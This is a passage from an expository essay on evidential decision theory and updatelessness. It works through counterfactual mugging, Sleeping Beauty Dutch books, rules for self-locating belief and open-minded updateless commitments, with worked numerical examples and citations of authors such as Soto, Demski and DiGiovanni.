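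Stastny notes that this reasoning does not work for a standard CDT agent, because paying in this branch has no causal effect on the other branch. It works for an EDT agent, even one born into the problem. The agent updates fully on its own coin and pays to benefit people it believes are real. If it were certain there was no heads branch, it would keep its money, whereas a fully updateless agent with an even prior would still pay.

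The same preferences change how an EDT agent responds to the termite letter. Imagine 10,000 owners, 100 of whom have termites, and suppose that one owner cares equally about all of them and is certain that they will all choose as it does. They lose $109.9 million in total if they pay and $100 million if they refuse. The owner learns a good deal about its own house from the letter but nothing about the total, so it refuses. An owner that cares only about its own house still pays.

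Once the coin has landed tails, an agent without these preferences has no more reason to acquire them than to adopt a rule that would make it pay. Acquiring them would also be a form of self-modification.

The approach also fails if the predictor bets on a digit of π instead of a coin. If she would have paid only for an odd digit and the agent knows the digit is even, e is 0 however large the universe is. Stastny thinks it makes no sense to have intrinsic preferences about what happens in an impossible world.

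One possible exception is that predictors elsewhere may have bet the other way and reward agents if the digit is even. Paying would then be evidence that copies that really exist receive money. But this requires the predictors' choice of bet to vary, because if the same process leads every predictor to the same digit and bet, no copy receives the reward.

### Two rules for self-locating belief

The two ways of updating on the termite letter differ over self-locating beliefs, or beliefs about who, where or when one is. Let n(x, w) be the number of observers in world w who observe x, counting a person once for each time they make the observation. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defines the two rules that matter most here as follows.

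**Self-indication assumption:** P(w | x) is proportional to P(w) × n(x, w).

Under the self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class, P(w | x) is proportional to P(w) if at least one observer in w observes x, and is 0 otherwise.

Under the self-indication assumption, an agent weights its credence in each world by the number of observers there who have the agent's evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the agent instead reasons as if it had been picked at random from a "reference class" of observers. A minimal reference class contains only observers with the agent's exact evidence, so that evidence counts only against worlds in which nobody has it.

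The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. Under the self-indication assumption, her credence in heads is 1/3, because there is one awakening after heads and two after tails. With the minimal reference class, it stays at 1/2, because she wakes at least once either way. Philosophers call people who answer 1/3 thirders and people who answer 1/2 halfers.

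The same difference determines how an EDT agent responds to a termite letter that may be a simulation. The table assumes that the prior probability of termites is 1% and that the owner cares about the real owner's money.

| What the owner believes | Expected utility of paying | Expected utility of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly real | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| It may be a simulation; minimal reference class | −$10,990 | −$10,000 |
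| It may be a simulation; self-indication | −$6,020 | −$19,802 |

If the owner pays, there are two readers of the letter when the house is sound, one simulated and one real, but only the simulated one when it is infested. If the owner refuses, there are two readers when the house is infested. Under the self-indication assumption, paying therefore makes it more likely that the house is sound, so the owner pays. In counterfactual mugging, one agent hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands, so both rules give s = 0.5.

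In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz says that the right answer for Beauty depends on whether there are norms that tie a person's beliefs at one time to her beliefs at another. If there are, he thinks halfing is the most plausible answer. If there are not, thirding follows. This bears on the defence of EDT that appeals to time-slice rationality, the view that a person's obligations depend only on her present state of mind. If Schwarz is right, someone who applies that view to belief as well as action will be a thirder, and thirding leads an EDT agent to make bad bets.

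### Bets that lose money whichever way the coin lands

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee a loss. Briggs (2010) constructed one for Beauty, and DiGiovanni restates it with a small bonus on each bet to make it attractive. With a bonus of 10 cents, the stakes are as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet offered on Sunday** | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
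| **Bet offered at each awakening** | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| **Total if Beauty accepts every bet** | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth 0.5 × 15.20 − 0.5 × 14.90 = $0.15, so Beauty accepts. When she wakes, EDT tells her to take her choice as evidence of what she does at any other awakening. If the coin landed tails, accepting now means that she wins $5.10 twice. With the self-indication assumption she values accepting at

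1/3 × (−19.90) + 2/3 × 2 × 5.10 = $0.17,

so she accepts again and loses $4.70 however the coin landed.

With the minimal reference class, she values the second bet at 0.5 × (−19.90) + 0.5 × 10.20 = −$4.85 and turns it down. A CDT agent that uses the self-indication assumption also turns down the bet. This agent treats its choice at any other awakening as fixed, so it counts $5.10 once and values the bet at 1/3 × (−19.90) + 2/3 × 5.10 = −$3.23.

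On Sunday, an EDT Beauty who expects to use the self-indication assumption would pay up to $4.85 to bind herself to refuse the later bet. She would pay nothing if she expects to use the minimal reference class, so in this problem, whether she wants to change herself depends only on which rule she expects to use to form her beliefs.

### The charge of double counting

Paul Christiano describes the problem as double-counting. In an example of his that DiGiovanni quotes, someone has 50% credence in a mathematical statement and checks it with a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it outputs "true". Christiano thinks the person should clearly bet as though the probability were 99%, but EDT with ordinary updating can lead them to take a bet that makes sense only at much higher odds.

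Suppose that 1,000 copies of the person, scattered across a large universe, check the statement on separate calculators. If it is true, 990 of them see "true", and if it is false, 10 do. Each copy that sees "true" can accept a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. They all decide alike and care about their total winnings. A copy that has updated to 99% values accepting at

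0.99 × 990 × $1 − 0.01 × 10 × $1,000 = $880.10.

Before anyone looked at a calculator, the same policy was worth 0.5 × $990 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,505. The first sum counts the calculator's reliability twice, in the 99% credence and in the number of copies that win or lose. With the minimal reference class, it is counted only in the number of copies, because somebody sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so each copy's credence stays at 50%. Each copy then accepts a loss of up to $99 for every dollar it could win, which are the odds Christiano considers correct.

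An agent that can copy itself can exploit the double counting to get good news. Suppose it can give $10 to charity or spend the money on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. It plans to buy the ticket and, if it wins, to make 1,000 copies of itself in its present state of mind, before the purchase. Under the self-indication assumption it is probably already in a world with many such copies, which is one where the ticket wins. It expects the charity to receive

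$100 × (0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99) = $91.

So it buys the ticket, although the charity will receive only $1 on average.

DiGiovanni defends combining EDT with this kind of updating. If Beauty can make a commitment on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she cannot, she wakes up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads, and given that belief, accepting the second bet is not a mistake. The dispute over whether she should care about a loss that was foreseeable only from her perspective on Sunday is the same as the one over agents born into a problem.

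DiGiovanni also sees no principled reason to avoid counting both factors. One world may be more likely than another, and it may also contain more agents whose choices match one's own. A commenter under his post answers that one can allow for Beauty's extra awakening by doubling either the probability of tails or the stakes, but that doing both gives the wrong odds. DiGiovanni replies that the first rule is for deciding what to believe and the second for deciding what to do.

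DiGiovanni also argues that the objection makes an agent's beliefs depend on its values. In the calculator case, the objection assumes that each copy cares about the others' winnings. A copy that cared only about its own winnings would value the bet at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01 and refuse, even after updating to 99%. If such a copy kept its credence at 50%, it would refuse even a bet that won $1 with 99% reliability and otherwise lost $2. DiGiovanni finds it "bizarrely ad hoc" to change how one learns about the world based on how selfish one is or how confident one is in EDT.

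### When the minimal reference class gives the best policy

DiGiovanni reports that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) proved that EDT with the minimal reference class is ex ante optimal under certain conditions. As he understands it, the proof requires that other agents act identically to the agent if and only if they are in exactly the same epistemic situation, and that the agent cares about their payoffs as much as its own.

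The reason is easiest to see if predictors work only by running exact copies of the agent. An act in response to x then has no bearing on whether x occurs at all, because x must occur before anyone can react to it. It also makes no difference in worlds where x never occurs. If the agent's responses to other observations stay the same, the ex ante value of a policy that assigns a to x is therefore

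P(x occurs) × EU(a | x) + a term that does not depend on a.

So the act with the highest EU(a | x) is also the best act to include in the policy. Hearing "tails" meets this condition if the predictor runs a simulation after heads. If she predicts in some other way, nobody hears "tails" after heads, and the unbound agent refuses to pay.

The best policy always passes this test, but if there are several observations, other policies can pass it too. In the example of asking for $10 or $20 after a coin toss, always asking for $10 passes, even though always asking for $20 pays more. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats EDT with a form of halfing as an equilibrium concept, distinct from ex ante optimality.

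The conditions of the proof can also fail. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) gives a set of bets that defeats EDT agents whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument relies on an act being evidence about what the agent would do with different but "symmetric" information.

In one such case, two Beauties share a bank account. Depending on coin tosses, there is only a white room (probability 1/4), only a black room (1/4), or both (1/2). One Beauty wakes only if there is a white room, and the other only if there is a black room. The following stakes are invented for illustration.

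| | One room | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet offered before the tosses** | +$13 | −$12 |
| **Bet offered to each Beauty who wakes** | −$15 | +$5 |
| **Total if they accept every bet** | −$2 | −$2 |

The first bet has an expected value of $0.50. A Beauty who wakes in the white room can rule out only the case where the black room is the only room, so her credence is 1/3 in one room and 2/3 in two. Both belief rules give these credences, because no world contains two people who see a white room. Her situation mirrors the other Beauty's, so she expects them to decide alike and values the second bet at 1/3 × (−15) + 2/3 × 10 = $1.67. The Beauties accept every bet and lose $2.

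DiGiovanni describes a case in which the condition fails the other way round, so that agents in the same situation may act differently. Ten people enter a room, and a fair coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays, say, $2 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of accepting has an expected value of 0.05 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.40 for each person.

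With the minimal reference class, someone who finds herself in a red jacket still gives heads a credence of 1/2. If she thinks her choice settles the others' choices, and cares about them, she values accepting at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 10 = −$4 and refuses. If she thinks her choice is no evidence about theirs, she values accepting at 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 and accepts. Under the self-indication assumption, her credence in heads would be 1/11, and she would refuse even without any correlation. So the minimal reference class, which protects an EDT agent in Briggs's case, harms it here.

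### Paying to spoil a warning light

Isaacs and Levinstein's Torture case, in which EDT recommends paying for a less informative signal, also depends on the belief rule. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture John if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails, and green with probability 0.9 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red, and his captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

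Isaacs and Levinstein reason that if John does not pay, his credence in torture after seeing a red light is 0.9. If he pays, the two lights are either red and red, or green and red. If they are red and red, the second light provides no evidence, and the chance of torture is 90%. If they are green and red, the evidence from the two lights cancels out, and the chance is 50%. As long as he is not certain that this is the first round, his credence in torture if he pays is below 0.9, so he should pay according to EDT. The exact figures depend on the rule for self-locating belief.

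| Belief rule | Credence in torture if he pays | Credence in torture if he does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Minimal reference class | 83.9% | 83.9% |

With the minimal reference class, John learns only that he sees red at least once. The chance of that is 59% whether or not he pays, because paying can only add a second red light to the first. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that an EDT agent with this rule would not pay the dollar, but they report a general consensus against the view of evidence behind it. The rule also has odd consequences. If the captors replaced each green flash with the series green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red, John would be certain to see at least one flash of each colour, so on this view he would learn nothing about the coin from any single flash.

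They also change the case so that the minimal reference class no longer helps. A second coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the first dim and the second bright, so John can no longer have the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, both belief rules give him a credence in torture of about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he does not, so he pays. Paying when he sees a dim red light is evidence that he would also pay if he saw a bright one. As with Conitzer's two Beauties, John's choices match although his evidence differs.

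In Isaacs and Levinstein's view, this case counts against EDT even by the "why ain'cha rich?" standard, because people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and end up poorer. Paying only produces more red lights, so each one is less alarming. They compare paying to giving a company that predicts migraines an extra fee to send false alarms as well. EDT would not recommend paying that fee in advance, though someone who had just received an alarm would be glad to learn that she had paid it.

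Before the first light, an EDT agent in John's position expects a 50% chance of torture whatever its policy, and a policy of paying costs it $1.09 on average. In the version with bright and dim lights, it would therefore pay up to $1.09 to bind itself to refuse, under either belief rule.

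## Why an agent might leave itself free to update

In principle, an EDT agent could bind itself once to a policy for everything it will ever do, since the best policy is never worse than the one it would otherwise carry out. A real agent may do better to bind itself only for some problems, or to leave itself room to reconsider.

### What an updateless agent still learns

An updateless agent still responds to what it sees, because it uses its observations to look up which action its policy prescribes. Only the prior it used to rank its policies stays fixed.

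Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) in places describes updateless agents as scared of information. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in the comments that learning means reacting to new information as one's past self would have wanted, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant. In Optional Newcomb, for example, an EDT agent pays a dollar not to see inside the box, while an updateless agent looks for free and still takes one box.

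Soto agrees and calls his own description something of a caricature. He is concerned that the agent has to decide in advance which of its later acts will depend on which facts. If an act depends on a fact, the agent can adapt to that fact, but others who foresee this may exploit the agent. He thinks no single rule for making this decision is right for every set of beliefs an agent might have, so an agent with a poor prior may decide badly.

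Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the choice between updating and being updateless by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, the agent has already updated on them, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless. Another commenter argues that information need never hurt an agent, because the agent can always do what it would have done in ignorance. Whenever it expects to misuse a fact, it can correct that part of its policy beforehand. Soto accepts that this works when judged by the agent's prior, but the prior may be mistaken.

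### A prior that leaves something out

The general argument for binding compares staying free with every possible policy. But an agent can bind itself only to a policy it can describe, and if it stays free, it may later carry out one it cannot yet describe. The best policy it can describe today may therefore be worse than staying free.

Suppose a predictor will play counterfactual mugging with an agent on Wednesday. If her coin lands tails, she will ask the agent for $1,000, and if it lands heads, she will give the agent $3,000 provided it would have paid. The agent can bind itself for free on Monday, or wait until Tuesday, when it can examine the coin first but binding costs $50.

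On Monday the agent assumes that the coin is fair, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $1,000. It has never considered that the coin might have two tails, in which case a payer loses $1,000. Suppose that when the agent thinks of this, it concludes that it should have given such a coin a credence of 40% from the start.

| Plan | By its actual credences on Monday | By the credences it should have had on Monday | After seeing that the coin has two tails |
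|---|---|---|---|
| Bind on Monday to pay | $1,000 | $200 | −$1,000 |
| Wait, and bind on Tuesday only if the coin is fair | $950 | $570 | $0 |
| Bind on Monday to pay unless the coin has two tails | Not considered | $600 | $0 |

By the credences in the last two columns, an agent does worse by binding itself on Monday to pay than by waiting. But the agent does not have those credences on Monday, and by the ones it does have, it is right to bind itself at once. The third plan shows that binding early was not harmful in itself. An agent that had thought of two-tailed coins could have bound itself on Monday, and would have expected $30 more than by waiting.

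An agent can also suspect that it has missed something without knowing what. Let u be its credence on Monday that some unforeseen fact, which it would discover by Tuesday, turns the gain of $1,000 into a loss of $1,000. Binding itself on Monday is worth 1,000(1 − u) − 1,000u and waiting until Tuesday is worth 950(1 − u), so even by its present credences, an EDT agent should wait if u is above about 4.8%.

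Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for when an agent comes to consider a new possibility. Many think that standard Bayesian theory cannot handle this without a defective catch-all proposition, such as "something I have not thought of is true". In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) rejects this argument and holds that the standard theory is well suited to the task. If she is right, an agent might provide for surprises in its policy, though it would still have to decide what to do about them. Soto grants that an agent can include its own ignorance in its prior and that this helps. But he says that "eventually your prior needs to end", and he thinks this happens long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

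### A prior that contains too much

A prior can also cause trouble by including strange possibilities. Abram Demski points out in *In defense of open-minded UDT* (2024) that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in. An agent that updates can discard the strange possibilities as evidence comes in, whereas an updateless agent keeps giving them their original weight.

Demski imagines a prior that includes Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone with a policy of updating. Suppose an agent's prior gives this world a probability of 0.1%, and that otherwise the agent will be on Earth and face one counterfactual mugging with the usual stakes. A policy of paying on Earth is worth 0.999 × $4,950 in expectation but forfeits the lizards' reward. If that reward exceeds about $4.9 million, the updateless agent will refuse to pay on Earth, even though it can see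 that it is not in Lizard World.

Wei Dai replies that ordinary Bayesian agents have a similar problem. Such an agent might avoid apples all its life because a god might reward this after death, and a reasonable prior would presumably give such gods little weight. Demski answers that an updateless agent has both this problem and the lizard problem, which he considers harder to solve. When another commenter suggests that worlds with the opposite rewards might cancel the effect, Demski admits he overstated it but doubts that everything cancels.

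The problem is worst for a fully updateless agent. An EDT agent that modifies itself after some years on Earth has already ruled out Lizard World.

One defence of fixed priors is that an agent must regard its own credences as the best available. Demski thinks this holds only when the agent can write out the alternative credences in full. Alice may expect her credences next year to be more accurate than her present ones without knowing what they will be. In that case,

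P(X | next year's credence in X is y) = y,

which philosophers call the reflection principle. An agent in Alice's position has a reason to leave some decisions to her later self, or to adopt a policy that defers to it.

### Too many policies to compare

Even with a good prior, finding the best policy may be impractical. An agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations and then choose between two acts could see 1,024 different sets of observations, and so has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits. Choosing an act for each set separately would take only 1,024 comparisons, but this gives the best policy only in problems where the agent gains nothing by binding itself. In other problems, it may have to compare combinations of responses.

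The agent could instead bind itself to a procedure. Whenever a problem arises, it would work out which policy would have been best according to the credences it has today. This postpones the calculation, but the answer still depends on today's credences and therefore on whatever they leave out. If the agent also wants to avoid updating on mathematical facts, it has to limit the calculation, because the calculation might reveal them.

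An agent short of time may have to settle for a rough plan, and an incentive to commit before others do can make it settle sooner. If it makes the plan irrevocable, it can't revise the plan after thinking longer.

### Between updating and complete updatelessness

Soto describes two extremes. An agent can update on everything, as ordinary EDT and CDT agents do, or it can commit now to a course of action and never revise it, which he calls complete updatelessness. He considers complete updatelessness the only dynamically stable option, meaning that an agent that has adopted it has nothing to gain from further commitments.

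An agent can have this kind of stability without discarding what it already knows, because an agent that is updateless only from the time of modification also has it.

Soto points out that infinitely many partly updateless rules lie between the extremes. Each lets some facts, but not others, change the weights of possible worlds. With two facts, A and B, there are four options: use both, only A, only B, or neither. Using only A is neither more nor less updateless than using only B, because each option uses a fact that the other ignores. With 20 facts there are more than a million options.

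An agent can also ignore a fact for a while and use it later. Demski illustrates this with a predictor who asks for another $100 every week because of the same coin flip, which landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, she would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which she predicted that the agent would pay. Judged by the original prior, paying is as good a deal each week as it was in the first, so an updateless agent pays $5,200 a year forever.

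An agent that meets Demski's condition of "eventual learning" acts on credences that lag behind its evidence but keep catching up. For instance, it might pay for ten weeks and then stop. Before the toss, this policy is worth 10 × $4,950 = $49,500, and the agent can lose at most $1,000. The policy is not stable, because before the toss the agent would also pay up to $4,950 to bind itself to an eleventh payment. Demski uses eventual learning to show that an updateless agent may fail to learn in a way that seems bad, but he does not claim that rationality requires eventual learning.

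Soto objects in the comments that this does not remove the conflict, because on any one occasion the agent either uses what it knows about the coin or ignores it. Demski replies that the two views are compatible. He claims only that an agent can get some of the benefits of each approach over a series of decisions.

### The dispute over stability

Sylvester Kollin disputes Soto's claim that EDT and CDT are unstable, which Soto based on their behaviour in counterfactual mugging. Kollin answers that the standard philosophical account of sequential choice is sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse to pay and never plans to do otherwise, so it is dynamically consistent in the usual sense.

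Dai suggests that Soto is instead testing whether an agent able to adopt any decision theory would keep the one it has. Before the toss, a sophisticated agent would turn itself into one that pays, so it seems to fail this test. Kollin compares the test to self-recommendation and thinks the result may depend on how one interprets sophisticated choice. Soto then explains that he calls a theory stable if agents who follow it always act as they would if they could commit themselves to a policy. Kollin finds this "a bit question-begging" and asks whether Soto considers instability in this sense a defect.

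An EDT agent can decide what to do without settling this dispute. It does not value stability for its own sake, so it will make itself stable only if it expects to gain by doing so. The expected gain is $4,950 before a counterfactual mugging, but it can be negative if stability requires following a policy fixed by a prior the agent has reason to distrust.

Soto is mainly interested in whether superintelligent AI systems would become updateless. He thinks it less than 50% likely that most of them would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that it would be a high one. One reason is that agents that stake everything on their priors, like gamblers who maximize their expected wealth, may not last as long as more cautious ones. But agents that update may lose resources to those that exploit them. Soto does not know which effect would dominate, and he thinks the outcome may depend on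 how each system was trained and what happened to it afterwards.

### Open-minded updatelessness

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a rule for agents that become aware of new possibilities after committing themselves. A "closed-mindedly" updateless agent ignores the new possibilities and keeps to its policy. An "open-mindedly" updateless agent replaces its prior with the one it now thinks it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows the best policy by this revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

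They illustrate the rule with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to swerve or dare. A predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. Alice sees his move before choosing her own. If she dares and he swerves, she gets 0, her best result. If he dares and she swerves, she gets −1. If both dare, they crash and she gets −10.

A normal predictor swerves if he foresees that Alice would answer daring with daring. Alice considers only normal predictors, so she commits to daring whatever he does and expects to get 0. Then she sees the predictor dare, and it occurs to her that he might be a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever her policy is.

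Let p be the credence she thinks she should have given to crazy predictors from the start. Under this revised prior, a policy of always daring is worth −10p, and a policy of swerving when he dares is worth −1. So an open-minded Alice swerves if p is above 1/10.

| Type of agent | Response if p = 0.05 | Response if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-mindedly updateless | Dares | Dares |
| Open-mindedly updateless | Dares | Swerves |
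| EDT agent that updates and has not bound itself | Swerves | Swerves |

The EDT agent swerves because, once the predictor has dared, swerving is worth −1 and daring is worth −10, whatever type of predictor he is. His move makes the open-minded agent think of crazy predictors, but she doesn't count it as evidence that he is one. Instead, she considers how likely a crazy predictor was before anyone moved. If she puts that probability at 5%, she dares and crashes.

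### What open-mindedness costs

Other agents can exploit an open-minded one. If p is 0.5, a normal predictor can foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he dares. She gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded agent would have made him swerve and got 0.

But by her revised prior, always daring is worth −5, so she still prefers to swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They also define a version that keeps its old policy whenever revising it would leave the agent open to exploitation, and in the example this version dares. They prefer the first version because they think the second gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

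An open-minded agent gives up the guarantee of dynamic consistency that a closed-minded one has. But a closed-minded agent can still be left without guidance, for instance if it discovers that the rules of a game forbid a move it had planned. In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, Dagon objects that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply is that the agent gives up no expected value according to the priors it now thinks it should have had.

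The loss of consistency may also be small if an agent rarely changes its model of the world. In *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, Weinstein (2012) considers decision-makers who adopt a new model when their old one fails a test. In his setting, someone who almost always follows Bayes' rule is open only to small Dutch books.

An open-minded agent might still want to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this requires at least one of three things: that staying open-minded takes more computation, that it could lead the agent to beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse, or that others respond differently to open-minded agents, as Alice's predictor does.

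The rule also needs an account of what prior the agent "should have had". One popular proposal, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the agent's old credences. An agent that gave rain 60% and sunshine 40%, and then thinks of snow and gives it 20%, would give rain 48% and sunshine 32%. Critics reply that a new possibility can itself be a reason to change those ratios. The agent also has to separate becoming aware of a possibility from learning that it is true, and in Alice's case the same event both brings the possibility to mind and is evidence for it.

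### Binding case by case or all at once

Some writers conclude from such difficulties that updatelessness is best seen as a modification an agent makes for situations it anticipates. On this view, an EDT agent chooses a policy using everything it knows and does well against the predictors it foresaw, which is arguably all one can ask. Going back to a prior from before the agent existed would magnify any mistakes in that prior.

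This view has its own difficulties. An agent that can rewrite itself as soon as it is built knows almost nothing at that point, so it may bind itself to something foolish. A longer series of modifications might also produce a rule too complicated for anyone to state as a theory.

If the agent knows which situations it will face, it can bind itself separately for each. Soto gives the example of an agent that doesn't know whether a distant digit of π is odd or even, and expects a predictor to use the digit in place of a coin. If this is the only problem in which knowing the digit would do harm, the agent can commit to paying the predictor, then learn the digit and use it for everything else. If the only use for the digit is to answer a question on a quiz show, the agent can commit to working it out for the show and forgetting it afterwards. But Soto argues that agents usually don't know which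 situations they will face, or which facts will matter in them.

The choice between separate commitments and a general one depends on how much the agent can foresee and how far it can trust its prior. Suppose that binding gains $1,000 in problems for which its prior is adequate and loses $1,000 in the rest. These figures are again invented. If the agent foresees 30% of problems in time to make a separate commitment, and makes no mistakes about those, binding case by case is worth an average of $300 per problem. A general commitment covers every problem. If the prior is inadequate for a share e of them, the commitment is worth

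1,000(1 − e) − 1,000e.

This comes to $800 if e is 10% and $200 if e is 40%. The general commitment is better when e is below 35%.

Stastny's general commitment, which also covers problems the agent did not know about when it committed, already has an open-minded element. When the agent meets a problem it had never imagined, it has to ask what probability it would have given that problem at the time of the commitment.

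An agent could also make a general commitment that leaves it free to update whenever it discovers that its prior omitted something important. If it could always recognize such problems in time, and lost nothing by staying free in them, the commitment would be worth $600 per problem when e is 40%. But a predictor who knew about the exception might try to trigger it, as Alice's predictor does by daring.
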